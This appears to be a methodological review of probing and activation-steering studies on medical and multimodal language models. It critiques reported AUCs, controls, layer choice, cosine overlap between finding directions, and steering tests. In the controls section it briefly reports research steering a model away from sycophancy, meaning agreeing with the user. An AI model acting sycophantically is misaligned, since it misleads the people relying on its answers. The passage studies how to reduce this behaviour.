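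Mall and colleagues write that six diffuse findings score in the "high 0.8s to low 0.9s", but in their tables only spondylosis and joint space narrowing do. Pulmonary oedema scores 0.853, pneumonia 0.843, osteoarthritis 0.842 and cardiomegaly 0.832. They use the higher range to argue that the directions capture the finding itself and not a single localised cue, but even scores in that range would not support this. A direction that responded to hospital equipment, or to the way staff position very ill patients, could reach the same score without any cue inside the lungs.

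The formula can also be used to check whether the tables are internally consistent. For 38 of the 41 findings, the reported AUC is within 0.05 of Φ(*D*/√2). The table below shows four of these findings and the three exceptions.

| Finding | Cohen's *d* | AUC from the formula | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.776 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.797 |
| Cardiomegaly | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.832 |
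| Scoliosis (chest films) | 3.26 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Rib fracture | 3.16 | 0.99 | 0.934 |
| Joint effusion | 1.53 | 0.86 | 0.803 |
| Lytic lesion (destroyed bone) | 2.51 | 0.96 | 0.881 |

A shortfall like that for rib fracture or lytic lesion can occur without a mistake. A few positive films with very large projections can raise the mean, and therefore *D*, without changing many ranks. Unequal spread can also produce a shortfall, but only if the groups differ in size, because with equal groups *s*² is the plain average of the two variances and the formula still holds for normal scores. If almost all the films are negative, *s* reflects the spread of the negatives alone. In that case, positives 1.9 times as spread out as the negatives would explain the whole discrepancy for lytic lesion.

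Small samples are another possible cause, and Mall and colleagues give no case counts beside these scores. With 20 positive and 200 negative films, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of nearly 0.05 by a common approximation, so the order of many findings in the tables could be due to chance. The choice of layer may also have raised the scores. Mall and colleagues describe scoring each finding on the held-out films and assigning it to the layer where its probe performs best. If they used the same films for both steps, the reported values are somewhat too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

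Mall and colleagues also tested the directions on realistic transcripts. For bones and joints, the peak projection was on average 1.81 times as high in cases with the finding as in cases without it, compared with 1.13 times for the chest. They take this as confirmation that the directions separate cases under conditions like those of deployment. But the difference for the chest is small. The projections are also strongest on tokens that discuss the finding, so the direction may be responding partly to the words.

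### What to compare a score with

An AUC of 0.5 is the right baseline only for a direction that carries no information about the films. Most directions carry some information, and much of it may be unrelated to the finding.

The simplest comparison is to shuffle the labels, compute a new direction and score it in the same way. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes text-only models for geographical knowledge, does this ten times and averages the results. Shuffling shows how high the score can get by chance, but it doesn't detect confounding. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of films, and a finding appears on 75% of the films from one and 25% from the other. A direction that separates the hospitals perfectly and ignores the finding has an AUC of 0.75. Shuffling all the labels lowers the AUC to about 0.5, so the 0.75 wrongly appears to show that the direction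 tracks the finding.

Shuffling the labels only among films from the same hospital fixes this. Each hospital then keeps its share of positives, the shuffled direction also scores about 0.75, and the apparent advantage disappears. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design on text-only models. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a chain of reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain do so more often, so the control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes score higher than this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detect more than position.

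A probe may also succeed because it has memorised its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

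A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4.

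*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this measure. One probe it tested reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared by this measure, although other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that random tags don't guarantee an uninformative control. If the activations identify the word, they already contain most of the information the control task requires.

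Control tasks also need adapting for X-rays. Words recur between training and test data but films do not, so no probe could predict a random label for each test film. A radiology version could instead give each scanner or hospital a random label, and a high score would show how easily a probe picks up the source of the film. A pneumothorax direction that really detects chest drains would be highly selective, because drains are a regular feature of the films and detecting them does not require memorising labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, is therefore too generous for medical findings when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

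Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score does not depend on training. Random layers alone can make a label much easier to decode, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits.

Running the prompt without the image shows how much the text contributes. If every film comes with the same question and nothing else, a text-only direction must score 0.5. If the prompt includes the patient's history, or if the wording differs between positives and negatives, it may score much higher. Testing the direction on films from another hospital shows whether it depends on local equipment and habits. Several of the pneumothorax classifiers described earlier lost accuracy on such films.

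Mall and colleagues report none of these comparisons for their 41 directions, and they don't say whether the prompts were identical across the two groups. Scores from the connector would have ruled out an influence of the question, but their tables give only one score per finding, with no separate connector results. The directions do separate held-out films, but the scores don't show how much of that separation comes from the finding, or whether a well-separated finding also responds well to steering.

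### MedProb: probing against prompting

*MedProb* includes more controls than most medical probing work, and they change the interpretation of its main result. It tests whether a model that answers a medical question wrongly has the right answer in its activations. The study uses 28 frozen vision-language models and three question sets: PATH-VQA, on pathology, and SLAKE and VQA-RAD, mostly on radiology. Every question has answer options, usually just "yes" and "no".

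At each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last input token to choose the correct option, using up to 1,000 labelled examples from the benchmark. They picked the best layer on a validation set and reported accuracy on a separate test set. One probe handles all the questions in a benchmark, so it predicts the correct option in general, not any particular finding.

The probes were far more accurate than ordinary prompting, averaging 79.5% against 57.1% for Gemma-4B, a small general-purpose model. Probing helped larger models less, since moving from Gemma-4B to Gemma-27B added 12 points under prompting but only 2.5 under probing. *MedProb* concludes that small models hold far more medical information than their answers reveal, and that the main bottleneck is extracting it.

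But the comparison favors the probe, which learns from up to 1,000 answered questions from the same benchmark, while the prompted model gets none. A classifier can learn regularities in a benchmark, such as phrasings that usually go with "yes", without learning any medicine.

To see how much the image contributes, the researchers retrained the probe with a black rectangle in place of every picture. They did this for two models on SLAKE and VQA-RAD:

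| Model and benchmark | Probe, real image | Probe, blank image | Prompting, real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, SLAKE | 82.4% | 67.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 84.1% | 67.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | 76.0% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.6% |

The real image adds 15 to 16 points on SLAKE, so the probe does more than learn how those questions are phrased. On VQA-RAD it adds only 7 to 8, and a probe with no image is about as accurate as the model prompted with the image. Pairing each question with the wrong image gave similar results. *MedProb* reports no such control for PATH-VQA, where the advantage of probing is largest.

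Poor formatting could also lower prompting's accuracy, since a model may favour the right option but write an answer the scoring software can't read. The researchers therefore skipped the written answer and compared the probabilities that three models gave to each option. Average accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.4%, still well below the probes' 78.6%. They attribute the remaining 14 points to richer information in the activations, but this control, like prompting, involves no training, so it can't rule out that the probes gained accuracy by learning answer patterns.

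Formatting probably matters more in another of their tests, on OmniMedVQA, where each question has four options. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 6% when prompted and 88% with a probe. Random guessing would score 25%, so the 6% score suggests that many of the model's answers were unreadable or in the wrong form. The researchers instead interpret the result as severely suppressed knowledge.

Giving the prompted model some labelled examples would make the comparison fairer. An appendix compares results with no examples and with three, still far fewer than the thousand used to train the probe. It labels these results as probing, but the figures without examples match those for prompting in the main results. Three examples helped only three of nine models, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 72.4% to 78.3%.

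Fine-tuning is the fairest control because it lets the model itself learn from the benchmark. *MedProb* fine-tuned two models on each benchmark's full training set and trained the probe on at most 1,000 of the same examples. After fine-tuning, prompting caught up with probing on PATH-VQA, where the original gap was largest. The probe still led on SLAKE, 84.7% to 79.5%, and on VQA-RAD, 70.3% to 59.5%. However, fine-tuning seems to have damaged the models on VQA-RAD, where prompting had scored 68% and 71% beforehand.

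Testing a probe on a different benchmark is another way to check whether it learned only answer patterns. A PATH-VQA probe for InternVL3-1B scored 82.2% on its own benchmark but about 57% on each of the other two. For InternVL3-1B and Qwen3-VL-2B, no probe trained on one dataset and tested on another beat prompting by more than two points. For LLaVA-7B, an older model, the best transferred probes still beat prompting by 4 to 6 points. These results show that most of the probes' advantage over prompting is specific to the benchmark they were trained on. They don't prove that the probes learned only answer patterns, because a probe that had learned real medicine could also fail when the subject changes from pathology to radiology.

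Some results support the researchers' interpretation. Fifty labelled examples were enough to score more than 71% on PATH-VQA, and a non-linear probe did no better than the linear one, so the result doesn't depend on a classifier that can memorise a lot. The controls support the claim that the activations contain information from the image that prompting does not fully bring out, though far less than the headline gap suggests.

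The researchers also compared 14 general-purpose models with medical versions built on them. According to their summary, the probe was more accurate on the medical version in 8 pairs and on the general one in 6, with differences ranging from 4.9 points in favour of the general model to 11.3 in favour of the medical one. The signs of these differences may be reversed, because the summary lists Gemma-27B as ahead of MedGemma-27B, while the detailed results give MedGemma-27B 83.3% and Gemma-27B 82.0%. For the pair with the 11.3-point difference, the layer-by-layer results also show the general model far ahead. If every sign were reversed, the medical version would still be ahead in 6 of the 14 pairs, so the conclusion that medical training has no consistent effect on decodability would still hold. But the results don't support the suggestion that reinforcement learning is especially helpful,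 because it is based on two pairs whose signs are in doubt.

### Patient race

Race is the most disputed attribute that can be decoded from chest X-ray models. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. This raised the worry that a network trained to detect disease might also represent race and use it in the diagnosis.

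In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argued that being able to read race from a disease model's features does not establish whether the model uses it. Racial groups in a dataset can differ in age and in how common each disease is, so a model may perform differently across groups for reasons other than using race. They therefore resampled their test sets to balance such differences. Balancing can show whether a disparity remains, but a model could still rely on race even if its average accuracy is equal across groups.

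## Finding the layer, and measuring overlap between findings

Each direction is specific to one layer, and its score depends on which layer the investigator picked. Mall and colleagues don't list the layers they picked for their 41 findings or the scores at the other layers.

In a layer sweep, the investigator trains a separate probe on each layer and plots the scores against depth. Picking the layer with the highest score tends to overstate that score, so the sweep needs three groups of patients: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer, and one to measure the score at the chosen layer. Suppose a finding is equally readable at all 32 layers of a decoder, with a true AUC of 0.80, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.88. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are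 correlated and the real inflation is smaller, but the highest score is still biased upward. A slightly higher score at layer 17 than at layer 19 is usually not evidence that the finding is more readable at layer 17.

### Readable, computed and acted on

At each position, the residual stream changes from one layer to the next as

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *f*ₗ,

where *f*ₗ is the output of layer *l*. Suppose that layer 10 adds a pneumothorax component at the last prompt token and layer 20 converts it into a higher score for "yes". Unless some layer cancels the component, it stays in the stream, and probes can detect it from layer 10 to the end. Adding the pneumothorax direction at layer 15 would change the answer. Adding it at layer 25 would do nothing, even if the probe happened to score highest there, because the model has already acted on the finding.

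The model may not have computed the finding at layer 10. The vision encoder may have computed it, and layer 10 may only have copied the result from the image positions to the last token. To locate the computation, an investigator would have to sweep the encoder and the image positions too, and probe the individual outputs *f*ₗ as well as the stream that accumulates them.

Each shape of the curve has several possible explanations. With a fixed prompt, the last token enters the first layer as the same vector for every film, so the AUC there must be 0.5. An early rise suggests that the encoder had already encoded the finding linearly, or that the probe detects something simple, such as brightness. A late rise can mean that the decoder needs many layers to assemble the finding, that the information reaches the last token late, or that the probe detects the model's upcoming "yes" answer. A curve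 that stays near 0.5 may mean that the model has lost the finding, encodes it non-linearly or keeps it at other positions. If the curve rises and then falls, later layers may have erased the finding or added enough unrelated information to obscure it.

### Drains and scanners in MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) probed MedCLIP's image encoder at successive depths. MedCLIP was trained to match chest X-rays with the text of reports, and its image encoder is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 16 blocks. The researchers froze the encoder and attached 17 probes, one after each block and one after the final pooling step. Each probe averaged the activations over all positions in the image before classifying the X-ray.

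Pedersen and colleagues wanted to know at what depth shortcuts appear. Boland and colleagues had earlier planted artificial shortcuts in training images and found that noise spread over the whole image emerged in early layers, while a small red square emerged in late ones. They therefore expected differences between scanners to emerge early, like the noise, and chest drains to emerge late, like the square.

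For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, the curves for films with and without drains stayed low and close together until block 13, then separated. For pneumothorax on PadChest, a Spanish dataset with films from two makes of scanner, the curves jumped at block 3. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the drain pattern is consistent with a localised shortcut that emerges late, and that the scanner pattern resembles a diffuse shortcut that emerges early.

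This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 17 probes predicted the disease, not the drain or the scanner. The curves show only the probes' confidence, defined as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, whether or not the prediction was right. In PadChest only 0.4% of the films show a pneumothorax, so a probe that had learned only that the disease is rare would give every film a probability near zero and have almost the maximum confidence. An early jump in confidence could reflect the rarity of the disease.

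Another possible explanation for the late jump is the length of the activation, which doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 numbers after the thirteenth block of a ResNet-50, where the last stage begins. The curves for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) also jump at block 13, even though Pedersen and colleagues saw no sign of a shortcut when they split those films by scanner. Averaging over positions may also contribute. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the first blocks average over 3,136 positions and the last over 49, so the signal from a thin tube is diluted far more in the early blocks.

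The data and labels add to the uncertainty. The PadChest test set had only four pneumothorax films from one of the scanners, and that scanner's films also carry an "R" marker, a localised cue. Software labelled the drains on films without a pneumothorax. It marked a drain on 46% of those films in the test set, which seems implausibly high, and it missed drains in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected. Training a probe at every block on reliable drain labels would show directly where drains become decodable.

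### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Researchers who want to steer a model often choose the layer where a probe performs best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on three general-purpose models that accept text, audio and images. The concepts were emotions, not medical findings.

They collected 375 samples covering five emotions in the three kinds of input, averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a probe at each layer. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the main model, they trained probes on audio or images and scored them by their accuracy on text, which is a harder test than ordinary held-out accuracy. They computed a separate steering direction for each layer from the difference between emotional and neutral samples, scaled it to 12% of the activation's length and added it while the model wrote. A separate classifier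 then estimated how strongly the text expressed the emotion.

Steering each of Qwen's 28 layers in turn required generating 16,800 texts. The effect was near zero at both ends of the network and peaked in between. For joy, the best layer was 18, where steering raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.194. The peaks for anger and sadness were much lower, at 0.079 and 0.040. The table gives the best layers for all three models, with depth as a fraction in brackets. Layers are numbered from 0, so Qwen's last is layer 27.

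| Model | Layers | Best layer to probe | Best layer to steer | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best probing layers are scattered over most of the depth, while the best steering layers lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the depth. Wang and colleagues call this band an "architectural invariant" and recommend steering there instead of at the layer with the best probe.

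Their clearest result is for Qwen's last layer. Adding the joy direction there raised the probability of joy by 0.021, and a random direction of the same size raised it by 0.019. Adding the joy direction at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549, about 26 times as much, but that comparison changes the number of layers as well as their depth. Steering layer 18 alone, on the same prompts, raised it by 0.152 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.313), about seven times the last-layer effect. Both ratios are unstable because their denominator, the last-layer effect, is indistinguishable from zero.

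A failure at the last layer is also unsurprising, because no later layer processes the added vector. The vector can only shift the next-token scores directly, and a direction that separates pooled activations does not necessarily raise the score of any particular word. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, a technique called the logit lens, and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 highest-scoring tokens at layer 23. They infer that steering works best after the emotion is represented but before the output word is fixed.

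The claim of a common band has less support. Wang and colleagues decided in advance that a gap of at least five layers between the two peaks would count as a dissociation, and all three models met this criterion. But two layers picked at random from 28 are at least five apart about 70% of the time. No model met their alternative criterion, a correlation below 0.30, and the correlations are positive, so layers with better probes did tend to steer somewhat better. Three depths picked at random would also fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. And MiniCPM barely responded to steering. Adding the joy direction at four layers raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its "best" steering layer is the peak of a curve that may be mostly noise.

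In at least one model, steering at the layer with the best probe had no detectable effect, while the same procedure worked at other layers. A failed steering test at one layer therefore cannot show that a model doesn't use a finding. Mall and colleagues don't say which layer they used to steer each finding, so some of their weaker results could be due to the choice of layer.

### Why the best steering layer depends on the test

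In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) also steered emotions in general-purpose models, but with a different design. They showed three models photographs of faces, asked how the person felt and measured the probability of each of six emotion words as the next token. For most experiments they used one layer about two-thirds of the way through the decoder, and added the steering direction only at the image positions.

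In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average on AffectNet, a collection of labelled faces, and lowered the other five by 1.43. Random directions of equal length changed either by less than 0.25. The effect on the matching emotion was 2.19 in InternVL3.5 and 1.29 in Ministral-3. To test whether Qwen also needs these directions at that layer, Xing and colleagues erased the five-dimensional space that distinguishes the six emotions. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 78.1%, while erasing a random space of the same size gave 99.0%. So the model acts on this information at or after two-thirds depth, although it still recognised the emotion in most cases without it.

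That depth is within the range of layers that Wang and colleagues propose, but the designs differ in ways that could change which layer works best. A vector added at an image position reaches the answer only if a later layer copies it to the last token, so steering there should stop working at layers past the point where the copying ends. Wang and colleagues added their vector at the end of the prompt and at every generated token, where it doesn't need to be copied.

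Activations usually grow longer with depth, so a step of fixed length disturbs an early layer more than a late one. Both studies compensate for this, but Wang and colleagues scale each step to the current activation, while Xing and colleagues use half the mean activation length at the layer. If a few positions have very large activations, they raise that mean, and the step is then much more than half the length of an ordinary activation.

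The readout can also shift the curve. A word's log-probability can change slightly even if the model never writes that word, whereas a classifier applied to the finished text gives a different result only when the text changes. In the Qwen3-VL experiments, adding the disgust direction made disgust the top answer on only 32 of 3,500 images. An investigator could find an effect in some layers by measuring log-probabilities but find none there by judging the written answers. For a radiology model, the steering sweep therefore needs to use the same positions, scaling and readout as the claim it is meant to support.

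### Cosine similarity

Two findings may have directions that overlap, and then a test of one is partly a test of the other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ of unit length it is simply

cos(*d*₁, *d*₂) = *d*₁·*d*₂.

It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Mall and colleagues computed the cosine for every pair of findings in each domain. The average absolute value was 0.335 for the chest and 0.305 for bones and joints. They describe the directions as distinct but structured. Two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(π*n*)), which is 0.012 for 4,096 dimensions. (Harrison.ai has not published the width of its model, so 4,096 is only an illustration.) Random directions would give averages like those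 reported in a space of about six or seven dimensions.

Their principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the directions vary most, also suggests that the directions share a small space. The first three axes account for 59% of the variance among the 17 chest directions and 56% among the 24 bone and joint directions. If the directions were unrelated, these shares would be about 18% and 13%.

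Part of this overlap may come from the comparison groups. If the negatives for every finding are mostly normal films, every direction contains the general difference between abnormal and normal. If this shared component were as long as the part specific to each finding, and the specific parts were unrelated, every pair of directions would have a cosine of 0.5. Xing and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean over all six emotions from each one, and a radiology team could subtract the mean over all findings in the same way.

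### Clinical similarity or shared patients

The strongest overlaps make clinical sense. Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) both appear as white areas, and they have the highest cosine among chest findings, 0.77. Central venous catheter and endotracheal tube, both support devices, have a cosine of 0.75. Fracture and spondylosis (degeneration of the spine) point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.76. Mall and colleagues conclude that the model "organises findings the way a radiologist would group them".

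But findings that appear in the same patients would produce the same pattern. Suppose that two findings add unrelated vectors *a* and *b*, of equal length, to the activation. Let *r* be the difference between how often the second finding appears with the first and how often it appears without it, and assume the same difference the other way round. By the same arithmetic as for the chest drain, the differences of means are *a* + *rb* and *b* + *ra*, and their cosine is

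2*r* / (1 + *r*²).

If consolidation appeared on 72% of the films with atelectasis and 25% of those without, and the same rates held for atelectasis on films with and without consolidation, *r* would be 0.47 and the cosine 0.77, even though the model represents the two findings separately. The table gives the difference between the two rates that would be enough, by itself, to produce some of the cosines that Mall and colleagues report.

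| Pair | Cosine | Difference in frequency that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis, joint space narrowing | 0.82 | 52 points |
| Spondylosis, spondylolisthesis (a slipped vertebra) | 0.81 | 51 points |
| Atelectasis, consolidation | 0.77 | 47 points |
| Central venous catheter, endotracheal tube | 0.75 | 45 points |
| Fracture, displaced fracture | 0.74 | 44 points |
| Fracture, spondylosis | −0.76 | −46 points |

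Differences of this size are plausible for several pairs. Patients with a breathing tube are usually in intensive care, where central lines are common. Radiologists use joint space narrowing as one sign of osteoarthritis, and a displaced fracture is a type of fracture. The resemblance between atelectasis and consolidation on the film probably matters too. Radiologists sometimes can't tell them apart, so their labels may also overlap.

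The negative cosine fits the clinical reading least well. Mall and colleagues attribute it to the difference between traumatic and degenerative disease, but an older patient can easily have both a fracture and a worn spine, and a model that represented them as opposites would handle that patient badly. A simpler explanation is anatomy. The bone and joint films include spines as well as limbs, spondylosis occurs only in the spine, and many fractures are in the limbs. The spondylosis direction would contain a component for "spine", and the fracture direction would contain the same component with a minus sign. If the findings had otherwise unrelated vectors, this component would need to be about 1.8 times as long as each of them to give a cosine of −0.76. It would also help explain why spondylosis, spondylolisthesis and kyphosis (a forward-curved spine) cluster together.

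Xing and colleagues provide some non-medical evidence that such geometry depends heavily on the images. They ranked the distances between all pairs of emotions and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models given the same source of examples, but 0.66 when the same model was given different sources. Disgust lay near anger with faces from AffectNet, but in all three models it lay nearer to happiness with faces from another collection, RAF-DB.

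Mall and colleagues report no figures on how often their findings occur together, so we can't tell whether shared patients and body parts explain their cosines. One could test this by recomputing the atelectasis direction using only films without consolidation, and the consolidation direction using only films without atelectasis. Fracture and spondylosis would need a comparison restricted to spine films. If the cosines did not change, shared patients and body parts would not explain them. It would also help to know which layer each direction came from, because directions from different layers can have a low cosine just because the model represents things differently at different depths.

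### What overlap does to a steering test

Whatever its cause, overlap affects every intervention. Let *d*ₐ be the atelectasis direction and *d*_c the consolidation direction. Adding one unit of *d*ₐ to an activation *h* changes its projection onto *d*_c to

(*h* + *d*ₐ)·*d*_c = *h*·*d*_c + 0.77.

Moving the activation one unit along the atelectasis direction also moves it 0.77 units along the consolidation direction. If the model then reports atelectasis, the consolidation component could be responsible. Moving the activation one unit along the fracture direction also moves it 0.76 units backwards along the spondylosis direction.

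An investigator can subtract the overlap and rescale the rest to unit length:

*d*ₐ′ = (*d*ₐ − 0.77*d*_c) / √(1 − 0.77²).

Adding one unit of this vector leaves the projection onto consolidation unchanged but moves the activation only 0.64 units along the original atelectasis direction. The subtraction removes contamination if the overlap came from shared patients, but if the overlap came from a real resemblance, such as whiteness in the lung, it removes part of what the model may use to recognise atelectasis.

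A low cosine doesn't guarantee separate effects either. Xing and colleagues extracted emotion directions from written stories as well as from faces. In Qwen3-VL, the story and face versions of each emotion had an average cosine of about 0.25 on AffectNet, yet the story versions steered the model's reading of faces almost as strongly (4.77, against 4.96 for the face versions). Two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.25 if each has a component of length 0.5 along a common direction and their remainders are orthogonal. If the model responds only to the common part, the two vectors will have the same effect. Xing and colleagues also split each vector into a part inside a small space shared across models and sources and a part outside it. The inside part produced nearly all the steering.

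The effect of steering on the model's answers therefore has to be measured as well as the cosines. Wang and colleagues steered with each of five emotions and scored the text for all five. They required the intended emotion to rise by at least 0.15 more than any other. Only joy passed in both Qwen and Phi-4, at 0.363 and 0.469. The same test with atelectasis, consolidation and lung collapse would show whether their directions have separate effects on a radiology model's answers.

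## Steering the model along the direction

In a steering test, the investigator compares the model's answers to the same film with and without a multiple of the direction added to its activations. At the chosen layer and token positions, each activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

and the later layers run as usual on the changed vector. The weights, the film and the question stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from α*d*. It is harder to establish that the change comes from the finding *d* is meant to represent, and most of the work in a steering test goes into that.

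### Positions, size and cases

A vector added at the last prompt token affects the first word of the answer, which is enough for a yes-or-no question. For longer answers, researchers usually keep adding the vector as the model generates text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes adding it at every token position, which in a multimodal model would include the image positions. A film may produce hundreds of image tokens, and a small pneumothorax might affect only a few of them, so steering them all may produce activations unlike those of any real film.

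The value of α means little by itself because activation lengths differ greatly between models and layers. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, steered language models that read hospital discharge notes. The typical difference between notes from different disease groups had a length of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. A push that steered Qwen was 0.02 times the typical difference in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction. The push was too weak to do anything, but without the random-direction count, the result would have looked like evidence that Gemma doesn't use the direction. At 0.55 times the typical difference, steering Gemma changed 118 answers.

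A natural scale for α is the gap between the two groups' mean activations. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) does not rescale the difference of means, so α = 1 adds exactly the average difference in activations between images with a concept and images without it.

Films without the finding are the right cases for testing sufficiency, because adding the direction can change little when the model already answers "yes" with near certainty. Investigators can also subtract the direction from the activations of films that show the finding. Subtraction differs from removal because a large enough step moves the activation past those of normal films.

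### Reading the effect

The logit of the finding's name is the most sensitive measure, since it changes even when steering is too weak to alter any word of the output. But the logit can rise without the word becoming more likely, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit rises by 5, the probabilities stay the same.

This may explain a strange result from Deng and colleagues. When they subtracted an object's vector from images that showed the object, the model mentioned it much less often, yet the logit of its name rose by about 14 to 18. (They report *e* raised to the power of the change, with values between 10⁶ and 10⁸.) They suggest that the model compensates by searching the image harder for the missing object. A general rise in all the logits would also increase the name's logit, and they report no other words' logits for this experiment.

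Subtracting the "no" logit from the "yes" logit cancels any rise shared by both, but it can't distinguish steering towards "pneumothorax" from steering towards "yes". Directions taken from the last prompt token are especially likely to include a push towards "yes". Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, demonstrated the problem in text-only models. The models judged whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, and answered A, B or C. Gao and colleagues computed a direction under one assignment of letters, then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. When all three labels moved to new letters, steering still favoured the old letter by about 3 on a log-likelihood scale, while the margin for the intended meaning moved slightly the wrong way, by 0.33 in one case and 0.97 in the other. The problem did not appear on a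 different dataset of moral judgements, where the effect followed the meaning.

A radiology team could run the same check by reversing the question. Steering along a pneumothorax direction should make "yes" more likely for "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "no" more likely for "Is this film free of pneumothorax?". A direction that only encourages "yes" would make "yes" more likely for both questions.

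Counting changed answers is closer to what a user sees, but the count depends on how near each film was to the threshold. Kale and Bajwa found that Qwen's yes-no margin on pneumothorax films averaged −3.91, so raising it by 3 would leave the answer at "no" on an average film. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a medical model, II-Medical-8B, that wrote the same letter for about 98% of notes. Steering more than doubled the average probability of the correct letter, from 0.062 to 0.135, but the model could easily still write the wrong one.

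Checking whether the finding appears in a generated report is the most clinically relevant way to measure the effect of steering, but also the noisiest. The phrase "no pneumothorax" names the finding but rules it out, so the investigator needs readers or reliable software to judge the text. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters and found that it agreed with them too poorly to use as evidence. Steering can also change a yes-or-no answer without changing the report. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026), steering text models with directions such as "desert" made them answer "yes" for 11 or 12 of 12 unrelated objects, including a piano, but added at most two mentions of the concept when they wrote freely about such objects. The directions came from yes-or-no prompts, which probably made answers in that format easier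 to steer.

### Controls

Any large enough disturbance can change the model's answer, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length. This control is weak because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to everything the model represents, and it may disturb the model much more or much less than the finding's direction does.

Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted α for each direction until they all shifted the next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They were steering Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The real direction moved the preference between two answers by 4.23 logits, more than any of 320 random directions. But one in twenty random directions moved it by more than 2.35 logits, over half as much. Among random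 directions chosen within the eight dimensions where the activations vary most, one in twenty moved it by more than 3.84 logits.

Shuffled-label directions test whether the extraction procedure would produce a working direction from meaningless groups. They are computed from the same examples with the same arithmetic, but the labels are assigned at random. Luo and colleagues did this by randomly reversing the difference within each pair of examples. They found that if all the pair differences share a large component, the shuffled average still tends to lie along it, pointing forwards or backwards, and rescaling restores its size. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because it shrinks the shuffled average equally in every direction and the rescaling undoes that. About a quarter of the 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real direction,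 all with cosines above 0.80. A shuffled direction that works may therefore be a near copy of the real one, so a study should report its cosine with the real direction alongside its effect.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a mean steering gain of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), compared with nearly zero for random directions, shuffled labels and directions matched by disruption. This is strong evidence that the labels matter. But a mean near zero doesn't show that each direction from shuffled labels has no effect, because those that point forwards and backwards cancel each other in the average.

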